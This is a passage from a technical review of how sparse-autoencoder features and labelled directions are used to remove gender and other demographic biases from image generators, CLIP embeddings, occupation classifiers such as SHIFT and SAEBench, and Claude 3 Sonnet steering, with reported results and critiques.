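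The SAE method had its largest effect on the newest model, SDXL, where the majority share fell by more than 6%. SDXL's Inception Score, a measure of image quality that is higher for recognisable and varied pictures, also fell by about a quarter, from 13.79 to 10.25. The score barely changed on versions 1.5 and 2.1, and fell from 16.10 to 15.72 on version 1.4. Scores for how well pictures match their prompts stayed about the same on every model. Wu and colleagues conclude that the method does not significantly affect quality, but this is hard to accept for SDXL.

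The biographies cover 28 occupations and the prompts cover 83, so the test included unfamiliar occupations. For an occupation without a stored direction, the method takes a weighted average of the 28 stored ones, giving more weight to those that resemble the SAE features of the new occupation word. Wu and colleagues do not report results separately for familiar and unfamiliar occupations, so the overall average could hide a failure on the unfamiliar ones. The axis also had to transfer from biographies to short prompts, but every prompt followed the same template, so the results don't show whether the edit works for a prompt such as "a surgeon talking to a patient", which describes two people without using the word "person".

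### Label-free directions inside diffusion models

Other researchers look for axes in the diffusion process itself. *SCALEX* (2025) cites two earlier methods, NoiseCLR and one by Park and colleagues, that extract open-ended directions from diffusion models without labels. NoiseCLR uses contrastive learning, which favours directions whose edits resemble each other and differ from edits along other directions. As with Voynov and Babenko's similar method, someone still has to work out what each direction means.

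SCALEX avoids this manual step by tying its latent directions to written prompts, so each direction has a description from the start. It can therefore check many associations between gender, race and occupation automatically. The prompts supply some of the information that labels would, as the word lists of Cyberey and colleagues do. SCALEX also has an exploratory mode that clusters concepts without needing categories in advance.

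*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) looks for the attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 that determine gender in the generated images, and debiases only those layers. To find them, it trains linear classifiers to predict gender from the activations after each attention layer, which requires gender labels. The paper reports competitive fairness and the best preservation of image quality among the methods it compares.

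The same comparison includes fine-tuning, which retrains the model instead of steering it. Fine-tuning substantially reduced gender and race imbalance but barely changed age imbalance. The imbalance measure fell from 0.564 to 0.050 for gender, from 0.558 to 0.198 for race, and from 0.752 to 0.746 for age. Image quality also worsened, from 120.06 to 161.47 on a standard measure where lower is better.

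Some recent work aims to remove labels from the correction as well as the search. *Debias Anything* (2026) pursues fairness and diversity in diffusion models without supervision. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) presents SelfDebias, a method that can correct a bias only if the model already generates the concepts involved. For example, it can't make female plumbers more common if the model never produces them, because there is no variation for it to find. GANSpace's makeup edit had a similar limit on men's faces.

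## Image embeddings: removing gender from CLIP

CLIP, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion uses, turns both images and text into embeddings, and gives an image and its caption similar embeddings. To search or classify images, a program compares each image's embedding with the embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a doctor" and takes the closest matches. The similarity between two embeddings of length one is their dot product, which adds up contributions from every direction, including gender.

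Suppose that the horizontal axis represents gender and the vertical axis represents occupation. A photograph of a male doctor has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), one of a female doctor has (−0.6, 0.8), and the phrase "a doctor" is slightly on the male side, at (0.28, 0.96). Scored by its dot product with the phrase, the man's photograph gets 0.936 and the woman's gets 0.600, although the phrase doesn't mention gender and both pictures show a doctor equally clearly. Setting the horizontal coordinate of both photographs to zero gives each a score of 0.768.

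Similarly, Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) found in *SEM* that CLIP's own embeddings of phrases naming a profession without a gender overlap with those of the male versions. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) cites a 2021 test in which gender-neutral searches returned about 64 men in every 100 pictures.

### From SAE features to one gender axis

Select-and-Project, which Bărbălau and colleagues published in September 2025, removes gender from the picture embeddings and leaves the search phrase alone. Their SAE learned from about 37 million images. The three rankings of its 16,384 features, all computed on the same reference photographs, work as follows:

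- The linear probe is a classifier that predicts gender from all the feature values. Features with the largest weights rank highest.
- The CLIP score is a picture's similarity to a phrase such as "a photo of a male". Features whose values correlate most with this score rank highest.
- The distribution distance, from a method called Stylist, is the average distance a feature's values would have to move to turn the men's distribution into the women's. If a feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3 on three men and 3, 4 and 5 on three women, the distance is 2.

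They select the top 16 features and use their encoder directions. Before the SAE applies its threshold, a feature's value on an embedding x is x·e plus a constant, where e is the feature's encoder direction. Projecting e out of x makes this value the same for every picture, so the feature can no longer distinguish men from women. Projecting out the decoder direction guarantees this only if the two directions are the same.

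The simplest edit projects out all 16 encoder directions, but this removes more than gender. According to Bărbălau and colleagues, the features represent combinations such as "human + male" and "human + female". If "human" is the horizontal axis and gender the vertical one, two such features could point along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Removing both directions deletes the whole plane, including any information about hair or eyes that CLIP encodes there. Subtracting one feature from the other gives (0, 1.2), which is purely gender, and removing that direction leaves the "human" coordinate intact.

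Their second version, which they call interpolation, applies this idea to all 16 features. A classifier learns to predict gender from the 16 values, and its weights w combine the encoder directions into a single axis:

v = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₆e₁₆

Features for the two genders tend to get weights of opposite sign, so the "human" part they share largely cancels. The edit then removes only the component of the embedding along v.

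### Fairness and accuracy on CelebA

Bărbălau and colleagues tested the edits on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. Their fairness measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the first 500 search results have the same gender mix as the collection. In an evenly split collection, a divergence of 0.114 would mean about 73% of the results show one gender.

The accuracy measure is the probability that a hair-colour classifier ranks a random picture with the right hair colour above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Bărbălau and colleagues compute it for groups that combine gender and hair colour, and report the lowest score.

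| Features chosen by | Edit | Divergence | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Distribution distance | Project out 16 encoder directions | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Distribution distance | Project out one interpolated encoder axis | 0.079 | 0.752 |
| Distribution distance | Project out 16 decoder directions | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Distribution distance | Zero the features | 0.061 | 0.528 |
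| Linear probe | Project out 16 encoder directions | 0.056 | 0.632 |
| Linear probe | Project out one interpolated encoder axis | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| Linear probe | Zero the features | 0.260 | 0.521 |
| CLIP score | Project out 16 encoder directions | 0.165 | 0.744 |

Projecting out all 16 encoder directions cuts the divergence by 0.079 but removes about half of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Interpolation restores almost all of the accuracy but cuts the divergence by only 0.035, less than half as much. In an evenly split collection, the share of the more common gender would fall from about 73% to 70% with interpolation and to 63% without it.

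Part of the larger gain may not be a real improvement. If an edit destroyed all the information in the embeddings, a search would return random pictures, whose gender mix would match the collection's almost exactly. Low divergence combined with a large loss of accuracy could therefore partly reflect damage to the embeddings.

For hair colour, the target is also questionable. CelebA's test set contains only 180 blond men, so a perfectly accurate list of 500 blond people from it could be at most 36% male. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) left CelebA out of their evaluation in *Debiasing CLIP* because they saw no significant gender bias when CLIP classified its pictures without further training. But for blond hair, Guimard and colleagues measured a gap between overall and worst-group accuracy of 13.6 percentage points for the smaller of their two CLIP models and 9.0 for the larger.

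Zeroing features, the usual way to edit with an SAE, did badly. With features chosen by the linear probe, it more than doubled the divergence, to 0.260, and left hair classification close to chance. The result also varied widely between splits of the data (±0.154). Bărbălau and colleagues compare this 0.260 with their own 0.079 and report a 3.2-fold improvement, but the two results differ in both how the features were chosen and how they were edited. Zeroing the features chosen by distribution distance gave a divergence of 0.061, although it reduced accuracy almost as much.

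The advantage of encoder directions also depends on the set-up. With distribution distance and no interpolation, encoder directions give about half the divergence of decoder directions, at slightly lower accuracy. With the linear probe and interpolation, the two give almost the same divergence (0.104 for the encoder and 0.103 for the decoder).

Bărbălau and colleagues also made a more useful comparison, with a labelled direction that needs no SAE. They trained a classifier to predict gender directly from the embeddings and projected out its weight vector. This raised the divergence to 0.146, worse than with no edit, and left accuracy at 0.754. They suggest that a classifier with access to every dimension picks up accidental correlations in the reference photographs, whereas the one in their method can combine only 16 chosen directions. This is some evidence that label-free features help even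 when labels are available, but it comes from one dataset, and they did not try removing the difference between group averages.

### FairFace and edits to the search phrase

Bărbălau and colleagues searched FairFace, a set of more than 100,000 photographs balanced by demographic group, with stereotyped phrases such as "violent person". Without editing, the divergence was 0.130. Projecting out encoder directions lowered it to 0.042 with features ranked by the linear probe and 0.048 with features ranked by distribution distance, so distribution distance, the better ranking on CelebA, was slightly worse here. The CLIP-score ranking raised the divergence to 0.346.

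FairFace labels only race, gender and age, so it has no separate task for measuring accuracy. When comparing methods, Bărbălau and colleagues report a divergence of 0.048 for Select-and-Project, the same as for projection without interpolation. Projection without interpolation reduced accuracy so much on CelebA that the FairFace result can't support a claim that the method improves fairness without reducing accuracy.

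The main alternative edits the search phrase. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) projects out the embeddings of phrases that name the unwanted attribute, so it needs no labelled pictures. On CelebA this gave a divergence of 0.071, slightly better than Select-and-Project with interpolation, but on FairFace it gave 0.340, far worse than no edit. Also on FairFace, Guimard and colleagues found that the projection raised the divergence from 0.139 to 0.335 on a smaller CLIP model but lowered it from 0.114 to 0.034 on a larger one, so a good result on one model doesn't reliably carry over to another.

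*BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem is the assumption that one linear direction fits every input. Its method estimates a new gender axis for each search phrase, then adjusts the phrase until it is equally close to relevant pictures of men and of women. This requires labelled reference pictures at search time. The method reached 0.019 on CelebA and 0.010 on FairFace. Adding Select-and-Project lowered these figures to 0.010 and 0.008, though the FairFace difference is within the reported margins of error.

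### Editing SAE features of the phrase

Guimard and colleagues also edit the phrase, but they use an SAE trained on 8.5 million captions. They first tested whether an SAE separates gender from profession. One classifier predicts a person's profession, and a second tries to recover gender from the first one's scores alone. The disentanglement score is

D = 1 − (accuracy from profession scores − chance) ÷ (accuracy from all features − chance)

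If gender is 95% predictable from all features and 90% predictable from the profession scores, and chance is 50%, then D = 1 − 40/45, or about 0.11. CLIP's embeddings scored as low as 0.05 to 0.15. SAE features scored 1.7 to 2.6 times higher for gender and more than five times higher for race, so they reduce the entanglement but don't remove it.

Their edit scores each feature from 0 to 1 for relevance to the search phrase and for sensitivity to gender, then multiplies its strength by

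M = (1 + relevance − sensitivity)²

A feature with relevance 0.2 and sensitivity 0.9 keeps 9% of its strength, and a typical value from neutral captions replaces the rest. A feature with relevance 0.9 and sensitivity 0.4 becomes 2.25 times as strong, minus a correction based on the neutral value. The gender scores come from phrases such as "a photo of a man", not from labelled pictures.

In a test with 100 professions, phrases such as "female doctor" had a similarity to "doctor" of 0.878 after the SAE edit, but only 0.415 after ordinary projection. The SAE edit also raised the similarity between the male and female versions of a profession from 0.956 to 0.974, while projection lowered it to 0.916. On CelebA, the SAE edit raised the smaller model's worst-group accuracy from 61.2% to 70.9%, while projection lowered it slightly to 60.9%. But on FairFace with the larger model, the SAE edit's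 divergence was 0.097, almost three times that of projection.

### A control with random features

An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, include a control that most studies of this kind lack. They trained an SAE on face photographs without demographic labels, then used labels to find features that were active for one group and not for the others. Their edit sets the strongest such feature for each group to zero, rebuilds the embedding, and mixes it with the original:

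v′ = αv̂ + (1 − α)v

Here v is the original embedding, v̂ is the rebuilt one, and α sets the strength of the edit. The comparison edit zeroed randomly chosen features instead.

Maximum skew measures bias as the logarithm of how over-represented the most favoured group is in the results, multiplied by 100. The unedited image encoder scored 18.8 for gender, which corresponds to about 60% of results from one gender in an evenly split collection. With α = 1, zeroing the gender features lowered the score to 10.5, and zeroing random features lowered it to 10.6. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from replacing the embedding with the SAE's imperfect copy.

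Replacing the whole embedding also lowered accuracy on an easy ten-class image test from 99.5% to 59.1%. An and colleagues recommend α = 0.6, which keeps accuracy at 97.5%. The gap between gender and random features is still tiny at that setting (13.9 against 14.1).

The control gave clearer results for other attributes. At full strength, zeroing age features reduced age skew to 72.7, compared with 90.1 for random features, and zeroing race features reduced racial skew to 43.5, compared with 57.6. Zeroing age features also reduced gender skew more than zeroing gender features did, to 9.2. An and colleagues found that 40% of the age features respond more to one gender, and that some age groups in FairFace contain more men or more women. They report that gender features in the text encoder affected only gender bias.

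Bărbălau and colleagues report no random-feature control. Projection with their poorly chosen CLIP-score features made the divergence worse, which suggests that the choice of features matters more for their edit.

### Beards, hair and glasses

A gender axis is hard to isolate partly because gender is visible in many other features. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE to reconstruct each embedding several times, using 1, 2, 4 and more active features. The reconstructions favour broad concepts at first and add detail as the number of active features grows. The researchers named features by comparing decoder directions with CLIP's word embeddings, which gave more than 120 usable concepts.

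A simple classifier trained to predict gender from CLIP embeddings of CelebA photographs was almost perfect (F1 about 0.99). Turning up the "bearded" or "glasses" feature in a woman's embedding pushed the classifier's answer towards male. In a statistical analysis, blond hair was associated with female classifications, and glasses had only a modest association with male ones. Glasses, unlike beards, are not strong evidence of gender, so the classifier had also learned incidental correlations in the photographs. The glasses axes in the face generators also overlapped with gender.

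Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, reached hair from the opposite direction, without telling their method to look for gender. Their 2026 study at the University of Hamburg starts from a finished image classifier and a set of pictures with the correct class labels, such as "blond" or "not blond", but no gender labels. The method has four steps:

1. Cut pictures assigned to one class into patches, and break the patches' activations into ten non-negative directions, called concepts.
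2. Take the pictures that the classifier got wrong, and shift each activation a small distance in the direction that reduces the error: a′ = a − d∇L, where L is the error and d is the step size.
3. Record which concepts this correction switches on or off.
4. Give a high score to concepts that switch on when the classifier had missed a member of the class, and off when it had wrongly included a non-member.

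The scoring is based on the idea that such mistakes come from misleading cues. For example, if a classifier has learned to associate land birds with vegetation and mistakes a waterbird photographed among bamboo for a land bird, the correction should remove the bamboo concept. On a bird dataset built around this problem, the high-scoring concepts matched the backgrounds, and suppressing them raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 45.9% to 63.8%.

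On CelebA, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy for blond hair from 43.4% to 53.8%, while overall accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.9%. The concepts matched the gender labels only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.16, and Vitry and colleagues think they represent the shape and length of hair. Suppressing random concepts gave an average worst-group accuracy of 45.4%, but the margin of ±17.9 points includes 53.8%, so the CelebA gain is suggestive at best.

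The method needs enough mistakes to learn from, and its small patches may miss a cue spread over the whole face, as gender is. Its results also show that an audit limited to labelled attributes can be too narrow, since anyone who tested this classifier only for gender could have overlooked its reliance on hair length.

### Gender after the edit, and effects on other biases

An and colleagues' edit makes search results less skewed, but classifiers can still recover gender from the embeddings. The classifiers they trained were right 95.9% of the time before the edit, 95.2% at the recommended strength, and 92.7% at full strength. A system that trains a new classifier on the edited embeddings could therefore learn to use gender again.

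In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) found that gender and race information also persists in SteerViT, an image encoder whose attention a user directs with a written prompt. With the prompt "the face", a simple classifier's accuracy rose from 0.90 to 0.94 on gender and from 0.61 to 0.64 on race. Prompts about the background lowered both accuracies, but never to chance.

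Bărbălau and colleagues acknowledge that their interpolation handles only attributes with two values, which excludes race and religion, and that each new model needs its own SAE. They also did not test whether reducing one bias makes another worse, a problem known as the whac-a-mole dilemma.

*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem in CLIP, though with car pictures. Each picture contains two misleading cues, the background and an added object. A classifier on unedited embeddings scored 38.7% in the worst group. PRISM, which uses a language model to list likely biases and then removes them, lowered that score to 3.2%. Giving PRISM the two actual cues raised it only to 17.7%.

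The two cues' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one leaves √(1 − 0.58²), or about 81%, of the other's length. Mertia and colleagues think the classifier then relies on what remains. Demographic attributes also overlap, and An and colleagues' results may include an example. At full strength, zeroing age features left racial skew at 63.0, while zeroing random features left it at 57.6. At the recommended strength the order reversed, with skew at 59.1 for age features and 61.0 for random ones.

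## An occupation classifier that relied on gender

A classifier that predicts people's occupations from their biographies can score well by recognising gender if most of the nurses in its training data are women and most of the professors are men. Such a cue is called a spurious correlation, or a shortcut. Most methods for removing one need examples in which it fails, such as biographies of male nurses. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) removed a gender shortcut without any such examples. Their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), finds the SAE features that drive a classifier's decisions, and a person chooses which ones to delete.

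### Ranking and removing the features

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted occupation perfectly. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The biographies came from Bias in Bios, which Wu and colleagues also used to train their SAEs for image generators.

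The classifier uses the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model built for research. It averages the activations from the second-to-last layer over all the tokens in a biography, then applies one set of weights to the result. Pythia-70M had 19 SAEs, one for the embeddings (the activations that represent each token before the first layer) and three for each of the six layers. The SAEs learned their features from general text, without gender labels. A later version of the study adds the larger Gemma 2 2B, for which SAEs were already public.

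To rank the features, the method estimates how much the classifier's error would change if each feature were zero. Let f be a feature's strength, and let m be the error on one biography, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct occupation. Then

effect = m(with f set to 0) − m(with f unchanged)

A positive effect means that the feature was helping the classifier to get the answer right. An exact calculation would need a separate run of the model for every feature, so the simplest version of the method uses the slope of m instead:

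effect ≈ (0 − f) × ∂m/∂f

A single backward calculation through the network gives the slopes for all the features. The estimate can be far too low when the classifier is already nearly certain, because the slope there is close to zero. For example, if m = log(1 + e^(−2f)) and the feature has strength 2, the estimate is about 0.07, but the true effect is 0.68. Marks and colleagues found that the simple estimate was too low for some early parts of the network, so they averaged the slope over ten strengths between zero and f, which gives about 0.77 in this example. They added up each feature's effects over the tokens of each biography, averaged the totals over biographies, and kept the features above a threshold, which left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.

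A person then inspects each of these features. For Pythia, they see the passages of general text that activate the feature most strongly, with the relevant words highlighted, and the words whose probabilities change most when the feature is set to zero. One feature activates on female-related words in biographies of women and makes words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, so the researchers removed it. Another activates on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), so they kept it. In total, they removed 55 of the 67 Pythia features and 43 of the 46 Gemma features. This step uses no gender labels, and the person doesn't have to suspect beforehand that the classifier relies on gender, but they do have to recognise that a feature is irrelevant to the occupation.

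The edit sets the chosen features to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. This avoids the damage An and colleagues caused in CLIP by replacing the whole embedding with an SAE's reconstruction. As an optional last step, the researchers retrain the classifier's weights on the same biased biographies, using the edited activations.

### Accuracy on the balanced biographies

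Profession accuracy is the share of correct answers on the balanced set. Gender accuracy is the share of answers that match the person's gender if "professor" counts as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that didn't use gender would score 50%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. The table gives all three as percentages. The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data.

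| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
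| Features chosen with labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen with labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Profession keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |

The first two measures also show who gained and who lost. Let s be the average accuracy on male professors and female nurses, who fit the shortcut, and c the average on female professors and male nurses, who don't. Since the groups are equal in size, profession accuracy is (s + c)/2 and gender accuracy is (s + 1 − c)/2, which gives

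s = profession accuracy + gender accuracy − 0.5

c = profession accuracy − gender accuracy + 0.5

The original Pythia classifier correctly classified 99.3% of the people who fitted the gender shortcut and 24.5% of those who didn't. SHIFT removed most of this bias before any retraining, changing the figures to 92.5% and 84.5%. Retraining then brought them to 95.1% and 91.1%.

On Gemma, SHIFT removed the reliance on gender but damaged the classifier. Accuracy on people who fitted the shortcut fell from 99.6% to 77.5%, while accuracy on the others rose from 35.8% to 74.5%. The worst-group accuracy was 50%, so one of the two groups that didn't fit the shortcut must have scored 50% and the other 99%. The edited classifier probably predicted one occupation too often for both men and women. Retraining corrected this and brought accuracy within a fraction of a percentage point of the oracle's.

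Gender still predicted occupation perfectly in the biographies used for retraining, so the classifier could have learned to rely on it again. But its predictions still matched gender only about 50% of the time, which suggests that profession had become easier to learn than gender. Information about gender may nevertheless remain in the activations, as it did after An and colleagues edited CLIP.

Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect, so the gains depended on which features the researchers chose. Choosing features by judgement worked about as well as ranking them using gender labels from the balanced set. On Pythia, the two methods had equal profession accuracy, but the researchers' selection did better on the worst group. On Gemma, the label-based ranking was somewhat better on both measures.

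Individual neurons, the single numbers in an activation, were much harder to use. The researchers could not interpret them well enough to choose by hand which ones to remove. Even when labels guided the choice, removing neurons left Pythia's worst-group accuracy at 41.5% and lowered Gemma's from 18.2% to 5.6%. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most important for gender also helped to identify the profession, a case of entanglement.

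The keyword method is a stronger alternative. It describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 words connected with the two jobs, such as "hospital", "patient", "tenure" and "dissertation", and trains the classifier on those 20 numbers. It needs no SAE and no list of unwanted features. On Gemma, it did much better than SHIFT without retraining but worse than SHIFT with retraining. When people know what a decision should depend on, listing those things may be easier than listing everything it should ignore.

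### Why gender was easy to remove

The experiment favoured SHIFT in several ways. Biographies of nurses and professors use different words, so plenty of evidence about the profession remained after the edit. The researchers had built in a single shortcut and knew what it was. The classifier also had only two possible answers, so an off-target effect could show up only as a wrong occupation. A language model that writes text could go wrong in many other ways. Ahsan and Wallace used SHIFT's method for clinical notes and saw little effect.

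Gender was also visible in individual words. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, examines where in Pythia the 55 removed features were. Ten belonged to the SAE on the embeddings, where each token's activation contains no information about its neighbours, so a feature works much like an entry in a word list. Removing only those ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to the 88.5% and 76.0% from removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

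The post also tests a method without an SAE, which deletes pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biased biographies and trains an ordinary classifier on the remaining text. With activations from an early layer of Pythia, this method reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. With activations from the later layer that SHIFT's classifier used, accuracy was only 86.5%, so the comparison with SHIFT depends partly on the layer.

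It is unsurprising that deleting words works, since the gender labels in Bias in Bios come from the pronouns. The post concludes that the dataset is too simple to validate SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. A harder test would use a shortcut that the model has to infer from the meaning of a whole passage, so that deleting a list of words could not remove it.

### From human judgement to an automatic benchmark

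SHIFT is slow to repeat because a person has to read every feature. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They use one SAE at the layer that the classifier reads, so the ranking no longer requires a calculation through the whole network. A feature's score is

score = (d · p) × (average strength on one class − average strength on the other)

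Here d is the feature's decoder direction and p is the classifier's list of weights. If d · p is 0.5 and the feature averages 3 on nurses and 1 on professors, its score is 1. A feature with the same average on both professions scores zero, whatever the value of d · p.

For each feature, Claude saw five passages that strongly activated it and five words it promoted, then rated the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. The researchers compared Claude's ratings with their own labels on 60 examples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.44 would mean that Claude and the researchers agreed 72% of the time. Claude often missed a relation that was there. The researchers had adjusted Claude's instructions after reviewing disagreements, so agreement on new features could be lower.

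The same study tried a faster alternative, which trains a second classifier to predict gender and removes the features that matter most to its predictions. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses this alternative for its spurious-correlation test. Because the method requires gender labels, the benchmark can show whether a few features contain most of the gender information, but not whether a person would have noticed that gender was the problem.

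The test uses four pairs of occupations from Bias in Bios (professor and nurse, architect and journalist, surgeon and psychologist, attorney and teacher). It also uses four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, with positive or negative sentiment as the shortcut. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

score = (accuracy after edit − accuracy before) ÷ (oracle accuracy − accuracy before)

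By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, on Pythia and only 0.30 on Gemma. Yet gender accuracy on Gemma was nearly 50% after the edit. A low score can therefore mean either that the classifier still relies on gender or that the edit damaged its ability to identify professions, and these problems need different fixes.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types for the benchmark. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs did best on the spurious-correlation test and the original ReLU SAEs did worst. Matryoshka SAEs learn broad and narrow features together, much like the SAE that Zaigrajew and colleagues used for CLIP. They were slightly worse than some other types at reconstructing activations, so choosing the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error could mean choosing one that is worse at removing gender.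 Matryoshka SAEs did not have the same advantage on Pythia-160M, possibly because smaller models represent professions and demographic groups less clearly.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training (2025)* found a similar trade-off, in which brief extra training made ReLU SAEs better at matching single features to known concepts but worse at removing spurious correlations.

When the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the scores of most types of SAE fell, while those of Matryoshka SAEs generally rose. The public SAEs for Gemma 2, which have up to a million features, also got worse as they got larger. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a broad feature splits into many narrow ones in a larger SAE. A single feature for female words might become separate features for "she" in medical texts, "she" in sports reports, and so on, and removing 20 of them would leave the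 rest.

Researchers have to choose how many features to remove. The main SAEBench results use 20, whereas *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable? (2026)* gives 10 as the standard setting. The ranking of SAE types was stable between 5 and 50 removed features but did not hold at 500. Finding the best number for deleting gender from a particular model still requires a test on balanced data, which SHIFT was designed to work without.

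### From classifiers to language models

Hegde's 2024 workshop paper, *Effectiveness of Sparse Autoencoder for understanding and removing gender bias in LLMs*, argues that SAEs can locate the parts of a language model that produce gender bias and help reduce it. It presents this approach as less demanding than fine-tuning or other kinds of steering, which can need substantial changes to the data and a lot of computation. This advantage depends on already having an SAE. Training one takes a lot of computation, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, although many people can then use it for different purposes.

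In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) examined whether a model can lose a stereotype and still recognise demographic groups. They tested Gemma 2 9B on associations between demographic groups and names, professions and levels of education, and compared two ways of choosing which SAE features to remove. One ranks features by their estimated effect on the model's answer, as SHIFT does, and the other by their correlation with the group. Removing features chosen by effect reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions while preserving the model's accuracy at recognising names. For stereotypes about education, removing features chosen by correlation worked better.

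SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned the shortcut, while concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the edit during training. Someone inspects SAE features or principal components, picks the directions u that represent an unwanted concept, and projects them out of the activations while the model learns its new task. This removes the activation's position on u before it reaches later layers, so the model cannot reduce its training error by learning to use it. The model can still learn gender from any other direction that carries it, and if u also carries information about the profession, training loses that information too. The same Alignment Forum post lists this work among the follow-ups to SHIFT that got promising results on more complex data than Bias in Bios, though still in rather artificial settings.

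### SAE features or labelled probes

Some researchers doubt that SAEs are worth using when labels are available. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? (2025)* reports that probes trained directly on a model's activations match or beat probes built on SAE features. Karvonen and colleagues also report that simpler methods outperform SAEs on several SAEBench tasks.

SAE features did outperform coordinates of the original activation in one of the benchmark's comparisons, where each probe could use only a handful of either. The probes that used coordinates were only 65% accurate. This supports the claim that SAE features are easier to interpret one at a time. It doesn't show that they are better for detecting gender, because an ordinary probe can use all the coordinates at once.

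A probe can detect gender accurately even if the model makes no use of it. When Karvonen and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Pythia-1B, accuracy was 94%, but it was still 84% on an untrained copy of the model with random weights. Much of what a probe detects may already be present in the words of the input. SHIFT instead ranks features by their estimated effect on the model's decision.

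The biographies used to train SHIFT's classifier also can't provide a labelled gender direction. All the men in them are professors and all the women are nurses, so the difference between the two group averages mixes gender with profession, much as it mixed gender with age in the face generators. Because the overlap is complete, no balanced sample is available, and projecting the difference out would remove the evidence for profession along with the gender shortcut. A cleaner direction would require labelled text from elsewhere in which gender and profession vary separately. Such text is easy to find or write for gender, so the objection to SAEs is strong in this case.

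The case for using labels is weaker when nobody knows what the shortcut is, because nobody knows what to label. A hiring classifier might rely on a sport, a postcode or a style of writing, and a person reading its most influential features could notice this without having suspected it. The SHIFT results partly support this, because judgements made without gender labels did about as well as a ranking that used them. But the judges knew that gender was the shortcut, so the results don't test whether people can notice an unknown one. The judges could also inspect only what the SAEs had captured. In Pythia, the SAEs missed between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, and a shortcut in that missing part would not appear as a feature.

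Researchers could use SAE features to discover that a classifier relies on gender, then remove that reliance with a different method, such as deleting the gendered words or projecting out a labelled direction. On Bias in Bios, deleting the words worked about as well as deleting the features. On CelebA, Bărbălau and colleagues got better results from an axis built from SAE features than from a classifier trained on the gender labels alone. The better removal method may therefore depend on how the data express gender.

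## Claude 3 Sonnet: 29 features related to social bias and politics

SHIFT edited a classifier that could give only two answers, but steering a chatbot can have side effects on anything it writes. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was the widest early test of these side effects. It measures how steering each of 29 SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet affected nine kinds of social bias, opinions on abortion and immigration, and results on two knowledge tests. Newer models replaced Claude 3 Sonnet long ago, so the exact numbers may not hold today, but the reasons steering had unexpected effects still apply.

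The SAE learned about 34 million features without group labels. The researchers chose 29 of these features based on the kinds of text that activated them. To steer the model, they added a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations throughout the prompt, including the user's question. They call this multiple the steering factor, and tried nine values between −20 and 20.

The bias questions came from BBQ and, like the political questions, were multiple-choice. The researchers tested knowledge with MMLU, an exam covering many academic fields, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They sampled ten answers from the model for each question, so small differences in the results may be noise.

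### Features for talk about bias

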